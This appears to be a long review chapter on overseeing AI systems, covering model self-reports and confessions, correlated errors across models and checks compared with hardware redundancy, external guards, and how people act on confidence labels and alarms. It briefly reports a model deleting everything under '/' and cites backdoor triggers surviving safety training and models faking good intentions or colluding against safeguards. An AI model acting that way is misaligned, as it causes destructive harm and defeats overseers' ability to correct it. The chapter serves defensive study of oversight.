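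An overseer has a special reason to ask a model about itself only if the model knows more about its own state than a second model could learn from the same text. Researchers call this extra knowledge privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing for it by checking whether a model describes its own state better than another model with the same outside information. The study applied this test to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models.

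Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compared a model's confidence with an outside reader's. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 factual and mathematical questions and varied how long it reasoned before answering. When it stopped too early, a program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Without any reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose as high as 0.80. On factual questions, longer reasoning made the stated confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, even though it didn't make the answers more accurate.

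They then gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning without the final answer or confidence. GPT-4o-mini listed the answers DeepSeek had considered and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. The more evenly the probability was spread, the higher the estimate of DeepSeek's uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.841 for spotting wrong answers, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence.

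Podolak and Verma show that a separate reader can recover a useful confidence signal from the text DeepSeek writes. They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and has to work it out by writing down alternatives, but their results don't show that the signal originates in the text. The rank correlation between the reader's uncertainty and DeepSeek's confidence was only 0.57, so the two often disagreed about which answers were doubtful, and DeepSeek may have used information that the reader lacked. The prompt also told DeepSeek to reason about its confidence, and in the published example it wrote "My confidence is high", so the reader could have picked up remarks like this.

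Barak and colleagues suggest that a model writing a confession has an advantage over an outside reader, because it has the same weights as when it wrote the answer and can still draw on its activations from that time, including any reasoning it never put into words. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning, which fits this idea. However, the model may have relied on reading its own answer, which an outsider could also do.

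Other experiments give mixed support. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about that behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used models' explanations of their answers to predict their behaviour in other cases. A model's own explanation improved these predictions more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Kapoor and colleagues' finding that one model can learn to rate another's answers also suggests that a model may have no special advantage in judging itself.

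The amount of private information may depend on the task. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could do well by learning which questions were hard for both. On questions that only one model got right, probes using a model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions but no better for mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that each model retrieves different facts from memory.

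A probe had that advantage, and Ferrara's experiments show that a model can fail to report something a probe reads easily. An overseer without access to the activations can use the private information only if training teaches the model to report it.

Barak and colleagues propose a direct test, which they had not run by January 2026. The same model would write confessions for its own answers and for another model's answers. If it did equally well on both, the overseer could have a separate model write the reports without losing accuracy. The test would be most informative when the visible text leaves out the shortcut, because a careful outside reader can report any shortcut the text reveals.

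## Why AI failures are not independent in the way hardware faults are

An overseer who doubts a model's report about itself can get a second opinion from another run, another model or a separate check. This helps only if the second source is right in some of the cases where the first is wrong. Engineers designing aircraft controls faced the same problem long before language models existed, and some of their hardware produces a status signal that people have good reason to trust.

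### Three units and a vote

Suppose three identical units each measure the angle of a wing flap. A simple circuit called a voter passes on the value that at least two units give, and it lights a warning if any unit disagrees. Each unit has a 1% chance of giving a wrong value on a flight. The units fail independently, which means that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. With $p$ for the chance that one unit fails, the chance that two or more fail is

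$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.000298$$

or about 0.03%. The warning is even more reliable than the vote. If one or two units fail, a working unit disagrees with them and the warning lights. A wrong value can get through silently only if all three units fail, which happens on one flight in a million.

Independent failure is a fair assumption for parts that wear out. A NASA group led by David Eckhardt writes in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that spare units can make hardware much more reliable because physical wear is independent. The group adds that the same conclusion doesn't immediately follow for software.

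Even hardware units share a power supply, a factory and the weather. The beta-factor model assumes that a share $\beta$ of each unit's failures comes from a cause that makes all the units fail together, known as a common-cause failure. With $\beta = 0.1$, each unit still fails 1% of the time, but 0.1 percentage points of that come from the shared cause. The chance that the majority is wrong is then

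$$\beta p + 3\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2 \approx 0.001 + 0.00024 = 0.00124$$

| | Independent faults | One tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three units wrong | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| Majority of five units wrong | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| All three units wrong | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

The shared cause accounts for about four fifths of the 0.124%. It also removes most of the benefit of adding units. Going from three units to five cuts the chance of a wrong majority by a factor of 30 when faults are independent, but by less than a fifth when a tenth of them are shared.

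The last row shows the effect on the warning. If the shared cause gives all three units the same wrong value, they agree and the warning stays off. Silent errors then occur on about one flight in a thousand instead of one in a million. A pilot who treats "all three agree" as a confidence grade would expect the agreed value to be right 99.9999% of the time, but it is right only 99.9% of the time.

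*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Designers of critical hardware therefore look for shared causes of failure and change their designs to remove them or make them less likely.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

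Copying a program three times gives no protection against its faults, because all three copies fail on the same input. N-version programming was an attempt to make the faults independent by having several teams write a program separately from the same specification, with a voter comparing the outputs. By 1986 the Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways had a similar system around Gothenburg, which turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed.

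Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had tested on several million cases. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

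The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when the expected number under independence was less than one.

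Even programs written far apart failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine also failed on all 323. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The specification was clear on this point, so the students made the same mistake in geometry.

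Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. In a later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that many of the coinciding failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The same inputs triggered these faults.

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how this can happen. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input $x$. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

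$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who never communicate produce programs that fail together more often than independence would predict.

When the same inputs are hard for many programs, joint failures can be far more common than independence predicts. If 2% of inputs cause half of all programs to fail and the other 98% cause no failures, the average program fails 1% of the time. Two programs then fail together on 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected under independence. A majority vote among three programs fails on 1% of inputs, exactly as often as a single program. If instead 1.25% of inputs cause 80% of programs to fail, the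 average failure rate is still 1%, but the vote fails on 1.12% of inputs, slightly more often than a single program.

According to the reply, a single student program failed on average 700 times in a million, and a majority vote of three programs failed 40 times in a million. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have dropped to about one in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independence, not that the method doesn't work.

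Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had never tested their own programs for independence. They also pointed to Eckhardt's group, which rejected independence too after testing 20 programs written by a process close to the one the critics preferred. The average failure rate there fell from 0.6% for one program to 0.02% for three, whereas independent failures would have produced a rate of at most about 0.011%. The shared failures were real but less severe. All of these programs were small and written by students, so the experiments don't establish how dependent failures are in other software.

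N-version programming was rare outside safety-critical systems because it was expensive, but language models have made code cheap to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions of the same program to see whether they fail differently. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than programs written by students who had never met.

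### Image classifiers trained apart

Neural networks raise the same question in a different form because they learn from data. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate that proving directly that a car's vision system is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. If the car had two independent vision systems and only a failure of both could cause an accident, 52 million images would be enough, because each system could meet a much looser standard.

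The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two systems' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. When each system fails with a small probability $p$, the chance that both fail is approximately

$$\rho p + p^2$$

For rare failures, the correlation $\rho$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the hardware example. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the requirement from 52 million images to about 37 billion. If each system failed on 1% of images and their failures had a correlation of 0.6, both would fail on about 0.6% of images, 60 times as often as if their failures were independent.

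Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between the errors of paired small image classifiers. When both networks in a pair learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 on handwritten letters and about 0.74 on photographs of animals and vehicles. Changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. Using separate training images reduced the correlation more, but it was still 0.58 on letters and 0.65 on photographs when the networks differed in all three respects.

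A second network is therefore a much weaker check than its overall accuracy suggests. On the letters, each network was wrong about 10% of the time, but the correlation of 0.58 implies that the second was wrong on 62% of the images the first got wrong. To learn how much a check adds, a developer should test it on the system's own errors, because its accuracy on all cases can be misleading.

The two networks failed together most consistently when they were most certain. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by how concentrated the networks' probabilities were. In the most certain group, the correlation was 0.99 or higher even for the most different pairs of networks. In the least certain group, it was about 0.25. If an overseer accepted the most certain answers without checking them, a second network would catch almost none of their errors. However, the 0.99 figure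 may rest on few errors. Mislabeled images would also produce the same pattern, since two good networks would both give the true answer and be marked wrong.

Developers can also train networks to fail differently. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each network away from the other's mistakes. The strongest penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty was more useful, reducing the correlation to about 0.5 and making the pair's combined answer almost one percentage point more accurate. To simulate different sensors, they also showed each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction. This lowered the correlation more efficiently, but still not enough to justify the reduction in testing.

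### Language models from different companies

Language models come from many companies, with different architectures and training methods, so an overseer might expect them to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

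| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models from different companies give the same answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong if both have average accuracy, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only two percentage points. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

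Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would also converge on them. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise measured agreement, especially among accurate models, which would all give the true answer and be marked wrong. Both effects make it harder to tell how alike the models are internally. Shared attraction to tempting wrong answers is still a problem for an overseer, because when two models choose the same one, it looks like a confirmed answer.

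For example, suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a second model also gets 150 of those 200 wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 150, the second model repeats 90 of the first model's errors, and only the other 110 produce a disagreement that would alert the overseer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the marking model, because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever the marking model had given the same ones.

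Forecasts allow a finer measurement because a forecast can be slightly or badly wrong. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each error was the model's probability of yes minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

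Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between their errors can't establish this alone, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. If half the questions resolve "yes", two forecasters who know nothing and give unrelated random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, will have errors with a correlation of about 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

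Whatever its cause, the correlation limits what a user gains by averaging the models. If the errors are equal in size and have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15% compared with a single forecast. If the errors were uncorrelated, the reduction would be 67%. The three models are well behind current ones, and newer models might differ from one another more or less than these do.

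Spiro also found a hint that people share the models' biases. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated the likelihood of "yes" most in roughly the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation covers only five subjects and could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the models probably learned it from text by people with the same expectations, and human reviewers would be a less independent check than they seem.

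An overseer who has to choose a second model would like to know in advance which ones fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of this in ordinary text. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's:

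$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}$$

Here $C$ is the length of a text after compression, and $xy$ is the two texts joined. If the texts compress to 100 and 120 units separately and to 150 when joined, the distance is $(150-100)/120$, or 0.42. Texts with more patterns in common give a lower number. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes of each response, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions explained. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text, not just which characters they use.

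They compared this distance with how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten sets of test questions, corrected for chance. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for the models' ability and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten sets. Similarity of meaning did not clearly predict shared errors once ability was accounted for, so two models can seem different to a reader and still make the same errors.

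The prediction is weak, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, with an excess agreement of 0.086, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models that write differently makes a group more reliable. For now, an overseer with marked cases would do better to count the errors two models share than to infer them from style.

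### Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

A worn bearing fails at a time that is hard to predict, and the bearing next to it usually keeps working. A model's fault is present from release and causes an error whenever an input triggers it. If 1,000 offices use the same model to read invoices and it misreads a new date format, all 1,000 make the mistake on the same morning. Comparing their results would not reveal the error, and replacing one copy of the model with another would not fix it. Sampling the same model several times may add little variety, as with the repeated tool calls that Zhao and colleagues observed.

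A check on an AI system is often shaped by the same training data as the system. A hardware voter learns nothing from data, but a probe is trained on the model's own activations, and a second language model is trained on much of the same public text. When Gottschalk and colleagues tested different data, architectures and starting weights, only different data clearly lowered the correlation between failures. A false claim that appears throughout the training text can cause the same error in both the model and its checker, much as it causes the consistent errors that self-assessment misses, and no rule for combining checks can catch an error that all of them pass.

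Hardware engineers can also measure a failure rate and expect it to hold while conditions stay the same. An AI system's failure rate is an average over a particular mix of inputs. In the earlier example, 2% of inputs each caused half of all programs to fail, and the average failure rate was 1%. If users send more of these hard inputs and their share rises to 10%, the failure rate rises to 5% even though the system has not changed. A vote among three such systems also fails 5% of the time.

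Establishing that two systems fail independently is just as difficult. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. One reason, according to Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation, is that showing the correlation is low enough to be useful would take about as many labelled cases as testing the whole system directly. Even then, a change in the inputs could make the result out of date.

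Finally, a fault in a model can also make its report about that fault wrong. A hardware voter that compares three yes-or-no signals has only eight possible inputs, so an engineer can test them all. A language model produces its answer and its stated confidence with the same network, from the same reading of the request, so one misreading can make both wrong, as in an honest but mistaken confession. Broken hardware can also send a false "healthy" signal, which is one reason to compare a unit with others rather than rely on its own status light.

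These differences are partly a matter of degree. A design error in a processor is present in every copy of the chip, and particular inputs trigger it, just as in software. But a large share of hardware failures come from wear and are independent, so redundancy can deal with them. For the AI systems measured so far, shared failures may be most of the problem. The image classifiers' correlations were around six times as high as the $\beta$ of 0.1 in the hardware example, though that value was only an illustration.

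### Guards outside the model

One response is to surround AI systems with simpler machinery rather than seek independence among them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the principle that engineers must thoroughly understand any component on which safety depends. They consider this infeasible for AI, so they would minimize the trust a design places in its AI parts. They propose guarding those parts with several layers of less complex systems, including some conventional components that engineers can verify.

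When a model confused the file "slash.txt" with everything under "/", a short program that permits deletions only inside one folder would have blocked the command, however confident the model was. The program doesn't read the request, so a misleading request can't make it fail along with the model. If the model issues a harmful command 1% of the time and such a guard misses 5% of them, harmful commands get through 0.05% of the time. A second model used as the guard might also miss 5% of harmful commands in general, but 60% of those the first model issues. Harmful commands would then get through 0.6% of the time, twelve times as often.

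Simple guards cover only what someone can write down as a rule. The folder restriction would not stop the model from deleting the wrong file inside the folder. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar limit for systems that act in the physical world. A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles, and detecting them usually requires machine learning. They suggest ways of reducing the trust placed in such a guard, including diversity and further layers, but the layers could still fail together.

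### Which alignment techniques fail together

The question of independence also applies to the techniques that developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Even if the failures are otherwise independent, a single condition that has a 1% chance of occurring and defeats all ten safeguards makes the overall risk at least 1%, no better than one safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

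Dung and Mai compare seven techniques and ask which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Five of the techniques are:

- human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer;
- AI feedback, which replaces some or all of those people with another model;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge;
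- representation engineering, which finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.

Another is Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In the table, "yes" means the condition could make the technique fail.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
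|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Models learn early to fake good intentions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
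| Good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three cheapest training methods, in the first two columns, share five of the seven failure conditions. A developer who uses all three therefore gets much less protection than three independent safeguards would provide. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the last condition clearly defeats both. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, although nobody knows whether debate works in practice with highly capable models.

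Dung and Mai's seventh technique is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models and a stronger model is then trained on the results. They rate it as safe from deception and collusion in their summary table but list both as risks in their discussion. Their whole analysis, which they call exploratory, rests on judgements of this kind. Counting the conditions under which a technique fails also ignores how likely each condition is. A technique with one likely weakness can be riskier than a technique with five unlikely ones, and two techniques marked "yes" for the same condition may still fail on different occasions.

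### Treating failures as attacks

Two of Dung and Mai's conditions, deception and collusion, differ from an ordinary fault because the system itself would be working against the safeguard. An outside attacker can do something similar by searching for an input that gets past every layer and then reusing it. An average failure rate is of little use in either case, because safety depends on whether a way through exists and how hard it is to find.

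Hidden triggers are a reason to borrow methods from computer security. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model had a hidden trigger that switched on unwanted behaviour. Feedback training, fine-tuning on good examples and training against attacks could fail to remove it, even when combined. Random testing would probably miss such a trigger too. If it appears in one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of including it, but someone who knows the trigger can use it every time.

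Security testers search for inputs that cause failures instead of sampling typical ones. They also assume that someone will eventually defeat a safeguard, so they limit what the system can do when that happens. If an agent can refund at most $50 without approval, each unapproved refund can lose at most $50, whether the agent was confused, deceived or deceptive. A daily limit would also cap the total loss if the agent repeated the error.

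Most of the failures measured in these experiments were ordinary mistakes, and security methods are poorly suited to estimating how often those occur. An overseer deciding whether "proceed" means 95% or 99% still needs a representative sample of marked cases. If ten skilled testers spend a month attacking an agent and find no way past its guards, the overseer has learned something about the worst case, but can't use it to estimate the chance that the next refund is correct.

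## How people act on a displayed confidence level

A calibrated confidence signal improves an overseer's decisions only if the overseer responds to changes in it. Someone who accepts every output, or checks every output, gets the same results regardless of the signal. When an overseer follows the signal closely, its accuracy determines whether their decisions get better or worse.

### Confident and hesitant advice on logic puzzles

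In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice that appeared to come from an AI system, along with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers had written the advice beforehand and made it right on ten puzzles and wrong on ten. The advice was still more accurate than most people would be unaided, since participants in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

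On eight puzzles, the AI showed high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. On seven, this was reversed, and on the other five its confidence was moderate. Fregosi and colleagues call the first group calibrated and the second miscalibrated, although calibration usually describes a whole set of answers rather than single ones. Every participant saw all three groups mixed together, and nobody told them which was which.

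The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. This gap comes from two mistakes: giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. The table shows how often people made each mistake for every time they avoided it. The figures are odds ratios, so they correspond only roughly to simple counts.

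| Stated confidence | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When wrong advice came with high confidence, people gave up a right answer about a third of the time. When the confidence was low, they did so about one time in eight. Confidence had a much larger effect on whether people accepted right advice. They accepted it about two-thirds of the time when the confidence was high, but only about one time in seven when it was low. Since most people started with a wrong answer, rejecting right advice probably did them more harm than trusting wrong advice.

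The experiment is better evidence that people follow confidence labels, as they did with Conlon and colleagues' robots, than of how much calibration helps. By definition, following the label led people towards the right answer on the calibrated puzzles and away from it on the others, so people who followed it at all would do better on the calibrated puzzles. Across the session, the high and low labels pointed towards the right answer on only 8 of 15 puzzles, and a participant who had worked this out would have ignored them. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between puzzles may account for part of the result.

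Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 4). Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatches, but a slightly larger share of high labels among the calibrated puzzles could produce the same difference.

Exaggerating a system's confidence sometimes made people's final answers more accurate in an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Fregosi and colleagues. This can work when the system is much better than the person and the person rejects too much good advice. But exaggeration would also make people accept more wrong advice, which matters most for an overseer who is supposed to catch the system's errors.

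### Confidence that people infer for themselves

Many AI systems don't display their confidence, so people have to guess it from how the systems behave. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on these guesses, each with 52 to 113 people recruited online through Prolific. In the first, participants watched another person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated from 0 to 100 how confident that person or robot seemed.

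Fast choices received higher ratings than slow ones. Choices about easy images also received higher ratings, but only when they were correct. These inferences make sense for people, who are usually quicker and surer when a question is easy, but less so for a language model, whose response time can depend on the length of the answer and the load on the servers.

The label also made a difference, as participants gave the robot an average of 54 and the person 46 even though the same statistical rules generated both sets of choices. The gap remained when a "computer algorithm" with no picture replaced the robot (57 against 48). It was smaller when the task was to pick the country with the larger or smaller population (63 against 59), and there was no overall gap for recognising emotions in faces.

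Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be accurate at some tasks and infer confidence from that expectation. To test this, they first showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The two then performed equally well, but participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident (59 versus 55). An overseer who has seen a system do well may therefore attribute unwarranted confidence to its later answers.

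In another experiment, participants made a choice, saw advice and could then change their minds. When the advice differed from their choice, the odds that they would switch were nearly four times as high if it came from an algorithm as if it came from a person, even though the two were equally accurate. This shows that the label affects behaviour, but not that inferred confidence is the reason, because participants may have thought the algorithm was more often right.

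People therefore still judge how confident a system is when it doesn't display a confidence level. Colombatto and Fleming suggest telling users how accurate the system is overall, and warning them when a quick answer is likely to look more certain than it is. Their experiments didn't test either remedy.

### Why most warnings can be false

A warning can be accurate in the technical sense and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, and a warning appears on 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 9,900 are right. The warning appears on 90 of the wrong outputs and 495 of the right ones, so the share of warnings that are true is

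$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

When only 1% of outputs are wrong, false warnings outnumber true ones because there are many more right outputs to trigger them. If 10% of outputs were wrong, 67% of warnings from the same system would be true. A developer who cuts the error rate from 10% to 1% without changing the warning system therefore makes each warning much less likely to be true.

People adjust their responses to how often a system's alarms are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe two common habits. Some people respond to nearly all alarms or to nearly none, depending on that rate. Others match it, so if 80% of alarms are true, they respond to about 80%. In four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, most people ignored a substantial number of alarms when half or fewer were true and they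 couldn't check them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

Matching works badly here. An overseer who checks a random 15% of the 585 warnings makes about 90 checks and finds about 14 of the 100 errors, while checking every warning would find 90. Using the losses assigned earlier for tool calls, 9 for an undetected error and 0.2 for a review, each check prevents an average loss of about 1.4. The overseer should therefore check every warning, even though 85% are false. If the loss for a review were 2, ignoring all the warnings would be better.

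The cry-wolf effect was much smaller when participants could check an alarm against other data, even when checking took more effort, but adding another task affected the result. These findings are fairly encouraging for an overseer who can open a flagged answer and read it, but less so for one with a queue of other work. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Manzey and colleagues cite analyses that trace a significant number of accidents in aviation and industrial process control to inappropriate responses to alarms.

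### Alarms with more than two levels

In 1988, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed a likelihood alarm, which shows how likely a problem is instead of only switching on or off. Their test had just four people and found an advantage over an ordinary alarm only when the participants' workload was high.

Suppose that, in the base-rate example, a stricter threshold picks out 60 of the 90 true warnings and 50 of the 495 false ones. The alarm would then show "stop" for these 110 warnings and "check" for the other 475.

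| Display | Outputs | Errors among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single warning | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| "Stop" | 110 | 60 | 55% |
| "Check" | 475 | 30 | 6% |
| No warning | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% |

Whether the extra grade helps depends on what the overseer did before. An overseer who checks each grade's warnings as often as that grade is right still makes about 90 checks but now finds about 35 errors instead of 14. One who checks every "stop" and ignores every "check" finds 60 errors with 110 checks. However, an overseer who used to check all 585 warnings would miss 30 errors they used to catch if they started ignoring "check" warnings.

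In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) tested how people act on displayed confidence levels. In their experiment, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic monitor examined 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container. They could not inspect the containers themselves, and they were solving arithmetic problems at the same time. The experiment compared three displays, which each raised 68 alerts but divided them into one, two or three levels.

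| Alert | True | Students' responses |
|---|---|---|
| One level: red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two levels: yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels: amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three levels: yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. If students chose which containers to repair at random within each level, the response counts imply about 22 unnecessary repairs with one level, 10 with two and 9 with three. The same calculation gives 13, 12 and 9 faulty containers left unrepaired despite an alert, but the experiment found no reliable difference in misses. With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small difference.

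The students nearly always ignored the yellow alert in the three-level display, as if it were green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore asked whether the extra level had helped at all, or whether the students had just used the display as a two-level alarm with a stricter threshold.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested that possibility with 60 students. They added a stricter single alarm that covered only the red and amber cases, so that 69% of its alerts were true. This alarm missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers, while the sensitive alarm missed only about one. Even so, the students who used the stricter alarm missed the fewest faults overall, because they responded to almost all of its alerts. Of the other displays, only the one with three alert levels clearly improved on the sensitive single alarm in helping students tell faulty containers from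 good ones.

This suggests that developers of AI systems should count the errors that remain after the overseer has acted, as well as those the signal flags. A warning that catches 90% of errors can leave more of them uncorrected than one that catches 60%, if people ignore the more sensitive warning. But the students had to act on the alert alone. An overseer who can inspect the output might respond more readily to a sensitive warning, as participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments did when they could check. A designer who could be held responsible for every unflagged error may also not accept a strict alarm. Zirk and colleagues see the display with three alert levels as a compromise in that case.

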